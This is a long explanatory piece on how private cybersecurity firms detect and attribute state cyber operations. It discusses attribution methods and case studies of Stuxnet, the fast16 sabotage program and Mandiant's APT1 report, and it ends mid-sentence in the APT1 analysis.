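# How Private Cybersecurity Firms Expose Covert State Cyber Operations

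## How a private firm finds and attributes a state operation

A state cyber operation is an intrusion into other people's computers that a government carries out or directs, usually to steal information and occasionally to destroy something. Governments rarely admit to them. Since 2010, private companies have supplied much of the public evidence about the best-known cases: Stuxnet, the malicious program (malware) that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant; the Chinese espionage group that the American firm Mandiant named APT1 in 2013; NotPetya, a destructive program disguised as ransomware in 2017; and the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020.

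Security firms, or vendors, sell protection, investigations or reports on threats, and this work lets them see state operations. Their software runs on customers' machines and sends back telemetry, the records that security products and networks collect automatically. Breached companies hire their investigators, who copy the disks and logs. The firms also keep large collections of malware, which analysts can search for samples related to a new find. An antivirus company often has a program running, with the owner's consent, on the laptops of a foreign bank, while an intelligence agency rarely does. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014), the standard academic account of the subject, takes almost all its evidence from company reports, which Rid and Buchanan found more useful and more detailed than anything governments had published.

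Detection means noticing an operation, exposure means making it public, and attribution means identifying who did it. Suppose a firm's antivirus software at a ship-broker in Piraeus reports an unfamiliar program that contacts the same web address every forty minutes. An analyst searches for the program elsewhere and finds it at two more brokers, in Rotterdam and Singapore. The firm has now detected the operation. It exposes the operation by publishing the web address and a fingerprint of the program, which brokers around the world use to check their own machines and remove the program. The firm still doesn't know who wrote the program, so it hasn't attributed the operation.

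Real firms often stop there, because of company policy or because they lack evidence. In 2013 the Russian company Kaspersky Lab described two espionage campaigns, Miniduke and Icefog, without naming even a suspected country. Rid and Buchanan note that both groups of intruders still withdrew. When the chief executive of the American firm CrowdStrike testified to a Senate committee about SolarWinds in February 2021, he referred to an "activity cluster" called StellarParticle rather than to Russia. CrowdStrike's *Naming Names* attributes this choice to company policy.

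### From an alert to a cluster

An investigation usually starts from an indicator of compromise, a technical trace that others can use to check their own systems for the same intruder. It may be an internet (IP) address, a domain name, or a hash. A hash, also called a fingerprint, is a short string computed from a file that stays the same as long as the file does. An indicator may also be a pattern of behavior, such as a series of emails in the same style to junior staff, followed by remote logins to other computers on the network.

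*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) gave analysts a way to organize such traces. It breaks an intrusion into events and describes each event by four features, drawn as the corners of a diamond: an adversary uses a capability (malware or a technique) over some infrastructure (servers, domains, email accounts) against a victim. Each entry has its own confidence value. The adversary corner is usually blank at first, and analysts fill in the others by "pivoting", or following an edge of the diamond from a known corner to an unknown one. In the ship-broker case, the program leads to the web address, and records of who else contacted that address lead to further victims, whose machines may hold a second program.

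The analyst then groups events that have enough in common. Caltagirone and colleagues treat this as a clustering problem. The analyst first defines the question (which of these events did the same adversary carry out?), then chooses the relevant features, gives each a weight of up to 1, and sorts the events. In their worked example, the features are an IP address, a malware hash and a three-step procedure. Sorting 17 items, each an event or a chain of events, produces three groups and leaves three items ungrouped. The result is a threat cluster, a set of intrusions that a firm judges to be the work of one group of attackers and tracks under a label, before or without naming a state. If the attackers are well resourced and pursue chosen targets over a long time, the industry calls them an advanced persistent threat (APT) and usually suspects that a state is behind them.

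Mistakes at this stage lead to more mistakes. Two unrelated crews may rent space from the same hosting company or use the same public hacking tool. Once an analyst has grouped them together, the second crew's traces become part of the group's definition and lead the analyst to add more unrelated crews. Caltagirone and colleagues call this overfitting and advise analysts to redraw their groups from time to time. In one large-scale case, analysts at first attributed intrusions involving Winnti, a remote-control program that intruders have used since 2010, to a single "Winnti Group". Roa, Suarez-Roman and Tapiador (2025) recount in *Hesperus is Phosphorus* that several groups turned out to be using it.

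Unit 42, the threat research team of the American firm Palo Alto Networks, has published the rules it follows to avoid this. Its analysts normally want at least two related events before they open a cluster, and they must record why the link is more than coincidence. They watch the cluster for at least six months before they call it a temporary group, unless a major incident yields exceptional amounts of data. A permanent name requires high confidence, evidence from several reliable sources and more than one tracked item at every corner of the diamond. Analysts grade each piece of evidence from A to F for the source and from 1 to 6 for the information. An IP address starts at 4, "doubtfully true", because one address can host many unrelated services and can soon change hands. A review board discusses each promotion. The process can take years. Unit 42 described a program called Bookworm in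 2015 and completed its link to a named group, Stately Taurus, in 2025. The score sheets are internal, so outsiders cannot check whether analysts follow the rules.

### What analysts compare

Tools are most useful as evidence when few people have them. Even private code can mislead, because several groups may get it from the same supplier. FireEye described such suppliers in 2013 as "digital quartermasters". Matching the code may then identify the supplier but not the user. Servers are useful evidence because intruders reuse them across operations to save money.

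Working hours can hint at where hackers are based. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers in 2014, they said the defendants had set their infrastructure to check for instructions during Shanghai business hours and switched it off for lunch. CrowdStrike attributed one campaign to Russia because most of the malware's compilation times, which record when source code was turned into a finished program, fell within the Russian working day. Rid and Buchanan call such patterns easy to fake and widely used, and they say much the same of language settings and slang left in code. Changing a clock setting is about the easiest way to plant a false flag, a trace meant to make an operation look like another group's work.

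Analysts can infer something about an operation's motive from its targets. One espionage program that came to light in 2014 contained the search terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which would interest few criminals. But attackers sometimes use the first victim only to reach another. In 2011 intruders broke into the security firm RSA and compromised SecurID, a login product that governments and businesses relied on, and a later intrusion at the arms maker Lockheed Martin reportedly exploited it. An analyst who looked only at RSA would have misread what the intruders wanted. An attack that reaches its victims through a product or update they trust is called a supply-chain compromise.

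Many practitioners hope to identify groups by their habits when indicators fail, because habits are harder to change than addresses. *From IOCs to Group Profiles (2025)* tested this on public profiles of threat groups and found that 64% of the groups had no unique behaviour, even after the researchers added exploited vulnerabilities and techniques from further reports. Firms hold finer detail than they publish, so their private profiles may distinguish groups better, but a match based only on published techniques is still weak evidence of a group's identity.

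### Where evidence gives way to judgement

Attributing an operation can mean identifying the machine, group, organisation or state behind it, and identifying one may not identify the next. In *Whodunit in Cyberspace*, Kuehn, Decker and Rauhut (2023) borrow a similar scheme from the scholar Herbert Lin: first the computers, then the people at the keyboards, then the entity ultimately responsible.

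The machine used in an attack is the easiest thing to identify, but identifying it reveals the least, because the server a victim sees usually belongs to an intermediary, who may or may not know about the attack. To link a group, or threat cluster, to an organisation, investigators often need to identify a person. CrowdStrike did this in June 2014. Its researcher Nathaniel Hartley started from "cpyy", a handle that turned up in several breaches, and used registration data to connect it to a man named Chen Ping. In the "office" folder of an online photo album, Hartley found pictures of military hats and of a building. He traced the building to Shanghai, where it was the headquarters of Unit 61486 of the People's Liberation Army. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing, but they report that FireEye and Kaspersky were more sceptical of research into online personas.

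Tracing an operation to an army unit identifies the state behind it, but tracing it to a contractor or a band of patriotic volunteers does not. In these cases, it is important to distinguish, as the Diamond Model does, between the adversary's operator, who does the hacking, and its customer, who benefits. A government may have ordered the operation, tolerated it, failed to notice it or lacked the means to stop it. Kuehn and colleagues consider determining the government's role the last and hardest layer of attribution, and think states are best placed to investigate it.

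Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three levels of analysis. The tactical level covers how the intruders got in, the operational level covers what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker ran it, and the strategic level covers who is responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from the tactical level to the strategic. Grouping already involves judgement, because somebody picks the features and their weights, but another analyst with the same data could repeat the grouping and dispute the result. Linking a cluster to a sponsor takes a different kind of reasoning, because files on a victim's computer hardly ever record who gave the order. The analyst infers a motive from the targets, cost and political timing, and then a government from the motive.

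Firms are badly equipped for that step. Intelligence agencies have what Rid and Buchanan call a wider aperture, meaning they can draw on more kinds of sources. When Americans investigated Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into their government's networks that came to light in 1998, they combined digital traces with intercepted communications, human informants and overhead pictures of suspect buildings. This allowed them to trace the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. A company can't use those three additional sources, and the law bars it from some of the alternatives.

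DomainTools, a firm that sells data on internet domains, concludes that analysts should either describe behaviour, which their evidence supports, or name a specific organisation or person in the rare cases where they have proof. It considers the common middle course, "linked to China", close to worthless because it treats a country with many competing agencies and contractors as a single actor. This seems right for someone defending a network, but it is less persuasive for a foreign ministry deciding which ambassador to summon, or for a citizen who wants to know which government is reading the opposition's email.

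### Confidence and rival explanations

Attribution is a matter of degree, so careful firms rate their confidence in it as low, moderate (or medium) or high. Zeltser's *Six Signals for Threat Attribution* traces this custom to the American intelligence agencies' Directive 203. Google Threat Intelligence's *Suspected Attribution* uses "Confirmed" for full confidence that some activity belongs to a named group, "Suspected" for high or moderate confidence, and "Possible Association" for low confidence. These labels all grade the link between an intrusion and a group; the link between the group and a government is a separate claim that needs its own grade.

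To avoid settling on the first suspect, analysts use the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. They list every plausible culprit, ask which evidence fits or contradicts each one, and report the best-supported answer along with any they could not rule out. Suppose the timestamps in the ship-brokers' program fall within Moscow office hours, and the suspects are a Russian agency, a Turkish trading house and a criminal gang in Moscow. The hours fit all three, because Istanbul keeps the same time as Moscow, so they don't help analysts choose between them. Eight months of quiet copying with no attempt at fraud counts against the gang. A piece of evidence multiplies the odds between two suspects by the ratio of its probability if the first were guilty to its probability if the second were. Evidence that is equally likely in both cases leaves the odds unchanged,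 however suggestive it looks.

### One group, many names

Security firms often give the same intruders different names. The Chinese-linked group that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon is Vanguard Panda to CrowdStrike and Bronze Silhouette elsewhere. Roa and colleagues collected 3,287 names from public sources and grouped them into 977 clusters by linking names that published sources said were equivalent. Of these clusters, 62% contain a single name and 2% contain fifteen or more. The number of names correlates strongly with the number of firms that have written about the group.

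Firms give the same group different names mainly because each firm sees only its own customers, though marketing may play some part. One firm may attribute two intrusions to a single group, while another attributes them to two groups or sees neither intrusion. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) acknowledges that exact comparisons between firms' groups are rarely possible for this reason. Provisional labels add more names because they remain in old reports. Mandiant called the SolarWinds intruders UNC2452, then APT29, and Google, which now owns Mandiant, has called them ICE RELIC since July 2026. Microsoft and CrowdStrike have compared their groups directly and matched more than 80, though Microsoft says it does not aim to create a single standard.

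Lists of aliases can also be wrong. Roa and colleagues found that one doubtful match, between "Dark Seoul" and "Bronze Edison", links a set of names that includes the North Korean Lazarus group to many Chinese ones. Deleting it removes almost 35% of the alias pairs in their largest cluster. Many of the names also include an attribution. "Relic" means Russia in Google's scheme, as "Bear" does in CrowdStrike's, so a reader who accepts the label also accepts that a state is the sponsor, perhaps without having seen any argument for it.

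### Questions to put to a case

Courts and governments apply their own standards of proof, but four questions help a great deal in judging any of these reports. What did the firm see, such as a file, a server, or a victim's internal logs? What did it publish, and what did it withhold? What could others check? A hash allows anyone with a copy of the file to repeat the analysis, but a firm without telemetry from the right machines at the right time cannot verify another firm's account of what happened on them. What later confirmed or refuted the finding? An indictment, a leak, or a second firm working from its own data may do so, but a second firm that only repeats the first one's conclusion does not confirm it.

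## Analysis of malicious code: Stuxnet, 2010

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Its makers designed it to damage the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz, in Iran. The companies that exposed it in 2010 had no access to the plant, but they had copies of the worm from other infected machines. They reverse engineered it, which means they read the finished program's instructions to work out what it did, without the source code or its makers' notes.

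### The discovery

In June 2010 an Iranian customer of VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Minsk, complained that its computers kept crashing and restarting. The case reached Sergey Ulasen, who led the company's antivirus engine team and later recounted the investigation to his new employer, Eugene Kaspersky, in *The Man Who Found Stuxnet*. Ulasen blamed a badly configured copy of Windows until he learned that freshly installed machines on the same network were crashing too. After some initial troubleshooting by phone, his team connected to an infected computer remotely and, with some effort, found the worm.

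Stuxnet hid its files and spread on USB sticks through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft didn't know about. One of its components carried a valid digital signature from Realtek, a chip maker. Windows uses such signatures to check who made a program, so analysts concluded that somebody had stolen Realtek's signing certificate.

VirusBlokAda tried to tell Microsoft and Realtek about the worm privately but got no proper response. Ulasen then published the details on the company's website and on a security forum. The journalist Brian Krebs reported the story, and a contact in the industry put Ulasen in touch with Microsoft's security team. Another researcher, Frank Boldewin, noticed that the worm looked for Siemens software used to run industrial equipment. Iranian officials never replied. VirusBlokAda was a local firm and did not have the staff for a long analysis.

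Larger firms took over the investigation. Symantec, an American antivirus company, began investigating on 13 July and later published the fullest account, *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010). On 16 July Microsoft issued a warning about the flaw, and the issuer of Realtek's certificate revoked it. On 17 July the security firm ESET found a new Stuxnet component signed with a certificate from another chip maker, JMicron. Many early reports described Stuxnet as a tool for stealing industrial designs, but on 6 August Symantec reported that it could plant and hide code on the controllers that run machinery.

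Kaspersky Lab, which later exposed several more operations that observers linked to Western states, was also studying the worm, as was Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control system security. According to Langner's *Stuxnet analysis*, his team downloaded a copy and spent three years on it. Rival teams could therefore check each other's analyses without asking a victim for permission.

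### Signs of cost

Stuxnet used four flaws in Windows that Microsoft had not patched. Such a flaw is called a zero-day if the software's maker doesn't yet know of it. Zero-days are hard to find and lose much of their value once somebody notices an attack that uses them. Symantec later learned that the magazine *Hakin9* had published a description of one of the four in April 2009. The two stolen certificates also suggested that the attackers were well resourced. They belonged to Realtek and JMicron, whose premises were close together, and Symantec speculated that someone had physically entered both. The attackers also needed plans of the target and a test site with the same industrial hardware.

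Symantec estimated that five to ten people had worked on the program for six months, not counting testers and managers. *The Lessons of Stuxnet* (Kushner, 2013) reports that Roel Schouwenberg of Kaspersky Lab thought a team of ten would have needed at least two or three years. That is 2.5 to 5 person-years on Symantec's estimate and at least 20 to 30 on Schouwenberg's. Both analyzed the same program, so reverse engineering can evidently measure development effort only roughly.

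Even the higher figure would not rule out a rich criminal gang, but the worm's behaviour was better evidence against one. In his October 2010 essay *Stuxnet*, the American security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out that the worm stole no card numbers or passwords and made no threats. A gang with four zero-days would also have done better to put each in a separate worm. Kaspersky's analysts reasoned similarly, and once they had ruled out money as the motive, they had no doubt that a state was behind the worm. But dozens of states could have paid for 30 person-years of programming.

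### Where the infections were

Infected computers connected to two web addresses, through which the attackers could send new instructions. Symantec began monitoring this traffic on 20 July. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 60% of them in Iran. The count left out machines that couldn't reach the internet. New reports from Iran stopped on 22 August, most likely because Iran had blocked the connection.

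Such a count shows where a worm ended up, which may not be where it started. Stuxnet's own files gave better evidence of its origin, because each copy carried a list of the computers it had passed through and the time of each infection. By February 2011 Symantec had gathered 3,280 copies and traced 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, which it did not name. All five had a presence in Iran. The attacks on them ran from June 2009 to May 2010, and in one case the first infection came only twelve hours after the program was compiled.

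In the autumn of 2010, many people thought Stuxnet's target was Bushehr, Iran's nuclear power station. Schneier traced this theory to Langner, who had called it "highly speculative". Langner reasoned that Iran had unusually many infections, that Bushehr was an attractive target, and that a Russian contractor there also worked in India, Indonesia and Pakistan, where infections were also common. The computer press repeated the theory, then the general press did, and the caveats were lost. Schneier objected that none of the evidence pointed to Bushehr in particular, and that nobody knew who had written the worm, why, or for what target. A note added to Schneier's essay on 7 October mentioned an alternative theory, that the target was the centrifuges at Natanz.

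Schneier was right to doubt that Bushehr was the target, but too pessimistic in guessing that the real one would never be known. Langner correctly identified Iran's nuclear programme as the target but named the Bushehr plant instead of Natanz. Infection counts by country could not have corrected his mistake, since both plants are in Iran.

### From motor speeds to a uranium plant

On an ordinary office computer, Stuxnet did little except spread. It targeted computers that engineers used to program certain Siemens programmable logic controllers, which are small industrial computers that open valves, run motors and read sensors. Stuxnet replaced the file that the engineer's computer used to communicate with the controller. It could then add its own instructions to the controller and show the engineer the controller's program without them.

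By September 2010 Symantec had extracted these instructions but could not identify the target. The instructions set a numbered address to a certain value but do not identify the device at that address, which could be a pump, a centrifuge or a conveyor belt. Symantec publicly asked for help from engineers who had programmed large industrial plants.

Before attacking, Stuxnet searched the controller's configuration for two identification numbers, which an industry body assigns to types of equipment. One belonged to a frequency converter apparently made by Fararo Paya in Tehran, the other to a model made by Vacon in Finland. A frequency converter controls a motor's speed by changing the frequency of its electricity supply. Stuxnet attacked only if the system had at least 33 of these converters, and only after they had been running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second, for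 some time. Mains electricity, by comparison, alternates at 50 or 60 Hz.

Symantec could calculate how long Stuxnet would wait before each attack. A counter started at 1,187,136 and rose by at most 60 a minute until it reached 2,299,104. At that rate, the first wait was just under 13 days. Stuxnet then raised the maximum frequency to 1,410 Hz for 15 minutes before letting normal operation resume. The counter restarted from zero, so the next wait was about 27 days at the same rate. The second attack lasted 50 minutes and set the frequency to 2 Hz, then to 1,064 Hz. During each attack, Stuxnet replayed earlier, normal readings on the operators' screens and blocked a routine that might have shut the system down safely.

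Linking these numbers to a plant required knowledge of that plant. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, compared them with what their research group, the Institute for Science and International Security, had learned about Iran's centrifuges. Iran's standard model, the IR-1, spins uranium gas in a tall aluminium tube called a rotor to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier. The plant connects its centrifuges into groups called cascades, in which the gas passes through a series of stages. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, later added details of how the cascades and their controllers were arranged.

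| In Stuxnet's code, as Symantec read it | At Natanz |
|---|---|
| Motors expected to run at 807–1,210 Hz | IR-1 often ran at 1,007 Hz (Albright and colleagues) |
| Frequency set to 1,064 Hz at the end of an attack | Nominal frequency of 1,064 or 1,065 Hz, according to two officials (Albright and colleagues) |
| Maximum raised to 1,410 Hz | Rotor breaks at about 1,400–1,432 Hz (Albright and colleagues) |
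| Six groups of 164 devices | Up to six cascades of 164 centrifuges on one controller (Langner) |
| Each group divided into 15 clusters | Each cascade divided into 15 stages (Langner) |

At 1,064 Hz, the wall of an IR-1 rotor moves at 334 metres per second. Wall speed is proportional to frequency, so at 1,410 Hz it is 334 × 1,410 ÷ 1,064, or about 443 metres per second. The aluminium can withstand at most 440 to 450 metres per second, so at 1,410 Hz the rotor is at about its breaking point.

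The groups of 164 devices appear in a separate part of the program, written for a larger Siemens controller. In the 2010 versions this part was unfinished and never ran, but Symantec could still read its layout. The code divides each group into 15 clusters of 2, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 16, 20, 24, 20, 16, 12, 8 and 4 devices. It would have sabotaged 110 of the 164 devices, but none of the 24 in the tenth cluster. According to Langner, fresh gas entered each cascade at Natanz at the tenth stage.

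The frequencies alone would leave some doubt, because other machines also have very fast motors. The layout is much stronger evidence, because some other factory would be extremely unlikely to have six groups of 164 devices, with each group divided into 15 steps.

Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used converters from either Vacon or Fararo Paya. Iran had not declared which ones it used, and officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited the plant, said the agency did not know. If Natanz was the target, the attackers knew things about its equipment that the inspectors didn't. That knowledge seems better evidence of an intelligence agency than the four zero-days, which a rich criminal could have bought.

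### Whether it worked

Code shows what its developers intended, but Stuxnet's actual effect is less certain. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, out of a peak of 8,692. In one of the plant's modules, operators had disconnected 11 of 18 cascades. IR-1 centrifuges often broke anyway, at rates of up to 10% a year according to officials close to the IAEA, but Albright and colleagues thought this was more failures than expected in so short a time.

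Analysts considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation for the centrifuge failures at Natanz but did not rule out badly made parts. The motors might not have reached 1,410 Hz during the 15 minutes Stuxnet allowed, and independent safety systems might have emptied the gas from the centrifuges in time to prevent damage. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months. In November 2010, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said that enemies had used software to cause problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges", without naming Stuxnet. His statement confirmed an attack on the centrifuges but did little to establish its scale. Three years later, Langner still wrote that the trouble at Natanz in 2009 could in theory have had a completely different cause.

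### Clues to the authors

Analysts found several traces in Stuxnet of the people who wrote it. A file path left in one component included the words "myrtus" and "guava". *Myrtus* is the myrtle genus, and the Hebrew word for myrtle, Hadassah, was the original name of Esther, the biblical queen who saved the Jews of Persia. Stuxnet also did not infect any computer that had the number 19790509 in a certain setting. Read as a date, the number is 9 May 1979, the day Iran's new government executed Habib Elghanian, a prominent Jewish businessman.

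Symantec described both clues and warned each time against drawing conclusions about who wrote the code, because attackers "would have the natural desire to implicate another party". It noted that "Myrtus" could simply mean "my RTUs", after the remote terminal units that do much the same job as programmable controllers, and that the number might be arbitrary or somebody's birthday. But Symantec also quoted the stories of Esther and Elghanian from Wikipedia, which probably helped spread the theory it was warning against.

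Schneier pointed out that Israel might have left the markers by accident, an enemy of Israel might have planted them, or Israel might have planted them so that people would suspect an enemy. This kind of false flag is easy to create, since anyone can name a folder "myrtus". Symantec could be more confident about the frequencies, because an attacker who changed 1,410 Hz to mislead an analyst would also have changed what happened to the centrifuges.

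The public case against the United States and Israel came from people who knew about the operation. In June 2012, *The New York Times* reported, from interviews with officials, that the two countries had developed Stuxnet together. Kushner wrote in 2013 that leaks from officials in both countries "strongly suggest" they were responsible, though neither had officially admitted it. Later reporting added details that analysts could not have found in the code. The journalist Kim Zetter reports in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* that the developers tested Stuxnet in the United States in early 2006, that President George W. Bush approved the operation after seeing the results, and that a Dutch mole installed the worm in Iran in the autumn of 2007.

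Officials who leak may boast, settle scores or leave out whatever embarrasses them, and the public can't inspect an anonymous interview the way it can inspect a file. In this case, though, the officials' story and the code both point to Natanz, and the Symantec analysts didn't need to trust any official to trace the frequencies.

### Older versions

The version of Stuxnet found in 2010 turned out to be a late one. Symantec's earliest known sample was at first from June 2009, but in February 2013 the company announced an older version, Stuxnet 0.5, which Arthur (2013) called a "missing link" in *Symantec discovers 2005 US computer virus attack on Iran nuclear plants*. The headline attributed the worm to the United States, as news reports commonly did by then.

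Somebody had submitted this version in 2007 to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products at once. *The Stuxnet Virus*, a textbook chapter on industrial security, gives the month as November. No antivirus company understood the sample at the time. The industry had held a copy of Stuxnet for more than two years before Ulasen's customer complained.

The older version contained a working attack on the larger Siemens controllers, for which the 2010 versions had only unfinished code. Langner explains that the plant's IR-1 centrifuges broke so often that Iran had fitted valves to isolate a failing one while the rest of the cascade kept running. Isolating several in one stage raised the gas pressure there, so each stage also had an exhaust valve to release the excess. The attack exploited this system by taking control of the valves and pressure sensors to let the pressure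 build up, which strains the rotors and can eventually turn the gas solid.

Langner considers this attack about ten times as complex as the later one on motor speeds, and much stealthier. Most accounts had covered only the later attack, and so had missed a change of tactics. Langner suggests that by 2009 the attackers cared less about being caught and wanted to see what such a weapon could do. The two versions show the change, but Langner's explanation is a guess about the attackers' motives.

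In April 2026, the American security firm SentinelOne extended this history again with its report *fast16*, which described a sabotage program compiled in the summer of 2005. The program altered engineering software as the computer loaded it, so that the software produced different results. SentinelOne compared the program's 101 search patterns with a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns, and the best matches were three packages for simulating things like car crashes, buildings and water flow. The firm could not establish which calculations the attackers wanted to spoil. Its researcher Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade had found the sample in 2019 but, Zetter reports, failed for years to decipher it until he and a colleague used AI.

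The next month Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) identified the calculations. The program searched two simulation packages, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, for models of high explosives and falsified the pressure figures once the simulated material passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and according to Symantec it can reach 30 only under the shock of an implosion bomb. A physical constant had again revealed the target, much as the breaking speed of a rotor had for Stuxnet. Symantec again had help from the Institute for Science and International Security.

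This identifies the activity as nuclear weapons design, but the program contains nothing that identifies a place, as the number 164 did. Iran is the most likely target, because researchers there used both packages, and because intelligence agencies believed at the time that Iran had a weapons programme. David Albright, the institute's president, told Zetter that he could not rule out other countries, such as North Korea or possibly Syria.

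SentinelOne says fast16 predates Stuxnet by at least five years, which is true only if Stuxnet is dated from its discovery in 2010. Zetter prefers to call them contemporaries. The attackers registered web addresses for Stuxnet in November 2005, about three months after fast16 was compiled, and may have been working on both at once.

As with Stuxnet, the best clue to who wrote fast16 came from outside the code. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service. Among them was a list of drivers, low-level components of Windows, which operators could use to identify other intruders on a computer and check whether to keep away. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on", which suggests that the NSA regarded it as friendly. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, called the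 program "almost certainly state-sponsored" and probably American, a much firmer claim than the one in the 2010 essay. The leaked list supports that view, though an ally's program might well have been given the same entry.

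## Tracing operators and their servers: Mandiant's APT1 report, 2013

Analysts learned much about Stuxnet's target from its code, but very little about who wrote it. Mandiant, which companies hire to investigate break-ins, tried to identify the people behind an espionage group from records of the group's operators using their own servers. *APT1*, Mandiant's 74-page report of 19 February 2013, concluded that the group was Unit 61398 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military.

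Three years earlier, Mandiant had written that the Chinese government might authorise such intrusions but that there was no way to tell how far it was involved. The firm said it based its new conclusion only on its own observations and public sources, not on classified intelligence.

### Seven years of investigations

Mandiant had found the group in the networks of 141 organisations in 20 industries since 2006, and 115 of the organisations were in the United States. The intruders kept their access for an average of 356 days in the 91 cases where Mandiant could tell when they left, and in one case for four years and ten months. They took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from a single organisation in ten months. Mandiant put the total theft at hundreds of terabytes, but it had to extrapolate because the intruders deleted their archives afterwards and victims had rarely recorded the traffic.

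A break-in usually began with an email tailored to its recipient. In April 2012 Mandiant's own employees received one that seemed to come from their chief executive, Kevin Mandia, with a link to details of a press release. The link, which nobody clicked, led to a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder control a computer remotely. In another case a recipient replied that the message might not be legitimate, and within 20 minutes somebody wrote back, "It's legit." Some firms called the group the Comment Crew because one family of its backdoors fetched web pages and read commands hidden in their HTML comments.

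### From the victims to Shanghai

Mandiant's argument links the victims to the group's servers, the servers to networks in Shanghai, those networks to the Pudong district, and Pudong to Unit 61398. The early links are much stronger than the later ones.

The backdoors contained the names of the servers they connected to, so Mandiant could find the servers by examining victims' machines. In two years it confirmed 937 server programs on 849 internet addresses in 13 countries. Of these addresses, 709 were in China and 109 in the United States. The intruders usually reached their victims through intermediate computers called "hop points", most of which they had hijacked from uninvolved owners.

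Mandiant watched some of these hop points. Between January 2011 and January 2013, it recorded 1,905 logins through Remote Desktop, a Windows tool that shows one computer's screen on another. The logins came from 832 addresses, of which 817 were in China, including 790 in Shanghai. Remote Desktop also transmits the user's keyboard setting. In 1,849 of the sessions, or 97%, the keyboard was set to simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. In its summary, Mandiant also gave 97% as the share of logins from Shanghai addresses. Its detailed figures instead show that 95% of the addresses were in Shanghai, but the difference hardly matters.

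The operators also left their addresses in a relay program called HTRAN. To use it on a hop point, an operator enters the address that should receive the victim's traffic. Mandiant saw this happen 767 times. The operators entered 614 different addresses, 613 of which belonged to the same Shanghai networks. This seems better evidence than the logins, because an operator who entered a false address would have lost contact with the victim. The addresses could still have belonged to other relays, but then the intruders would have been using hundreds of relays in Shanghai and almost none elsewhere.

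Mandiant had weaker evidence for narrowing the location from Shanghai to its Pudong district. Nearly all the addresses fell within four networks of the phone company China Unicom, each with about 131,000 addresses. Mandiant inferred that two of the four networks served Pudong because their public registration records list a contact on Pudong Avenue. But the contact had a China Unicom email address, so the street address may just be the company's office. These two networks also accounted for only 331 of the 832 login addresses. The busiest network, with 445, had no stated connection to Pudong.

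### Three operators

Mandiant described three of the group's members by their online names. The hackers had been careless, partly because of censorship. China blocks Facebook and Twitter, so the easiest way for them to use those sites was through the foreign servers they had hijacked for their work, where investigators might be watching.

"UglyGorilla" left the longest trail. In January 2004, in an online discussion hosted by the army's newspaper, he asked a Chinese military professor whether China had "cyber troops" as the United States did. That October he used the same email address to register hugesoft.org, a domain the group still controlled in 2013. He signed a piece of malware in 2007. An account under that alias on a programmers' website gave his real name as Wang Dong. In 2011 the activist group Anonymous leaked the user list of rootkit.com, a security research site, which listed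 his email address beside an internet address in one of the four Shanghai networks. The list is a useful check on Mandiant's findings because the company had no part in creating it.

Mandiant watched the second operator, "DOTA", create email accounts for sending malicious messages. When Google texted a verification code to a Shanghai mobile number, he entered it within seconds, so he probably had the phone beside him. He often used the password "2j3c1k". Mandiant read this as "2nd Bureau, 3rd Division, 1st Section", with the letters abbreviating the Chinese words. Unit 61398 is the army's cover number for the 2nd Bureau of the General Staff's Third Department, which intercepts communications. The password is the only technical trace in the report that might point to the unit itself, but Mandiant had to guess its meaning, and other parts of the General Staff use the same structure.

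The third, "SuperHard", wrote malware and gave his location as Pudong. Other Chinese groups used his tools too, so he may have been a supplier.

These three trails make a convincing case that the operators were Chinese and worked in Shanghai, and that one was interested in military hacking. But none connects an operator to Unit 61398's headquarters, and Mandiant had nothing like the photographs that CrowdStrike used a year later to connect Chen Ping to the headquarters of Unit 61486.

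### Matching the group to the unit

For the last step, Mandiant collected public information about Unit 61398 and compared it with what it knew of APT1. A table near the end of the report, shortened here, sets out the comparison.

| Characteristic | APT1, as Mandiant observed it | Unit 61398, from public sources |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Steals from English-speaking organisations and from industries in China's five-year plan | Operates against English-speaking targets |
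| Methods | Organised and disciplined; does not steal money or destroy property | "Military-grade" operations |
| Scale | 141 victims; dozens of operators, probably hundreds | Hundreds of staff, perhaps thousands |
| Expertise | English, hacking, writing malware | Requires English; recruits at technical universities |
| Location | Shanghai networks, two of them linked to Pudong; a Shanghai phone number | Headquarters in Pudong |
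| Infrastructure | Mostly China Unicom networks, some China Telecom | Fibre-optic lines built with China Telecom |

The match in mission is weak evidence. Mandiant is an American firm, so most of the victims it sees will be English-speaking, whoever attacked them. It counted at least four of the seven "strategic emerging industries" in China's plan among the group's targets, but the thefts began in 2006 and the plan dates from 2011. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, asked in the Internet Governance Project's *China, the US and cybersecurity* (2013) why a unit working from the plan would have skipped three of the seven, and called the match a spurious correlation. Carr showed in *Mandiant's APT1 "Mission" problem* that France, Russia, Israel and South Korea had similar research priorities. Mandiant itself wrote elsewhere in the report that the group "does not target industries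 systematically".

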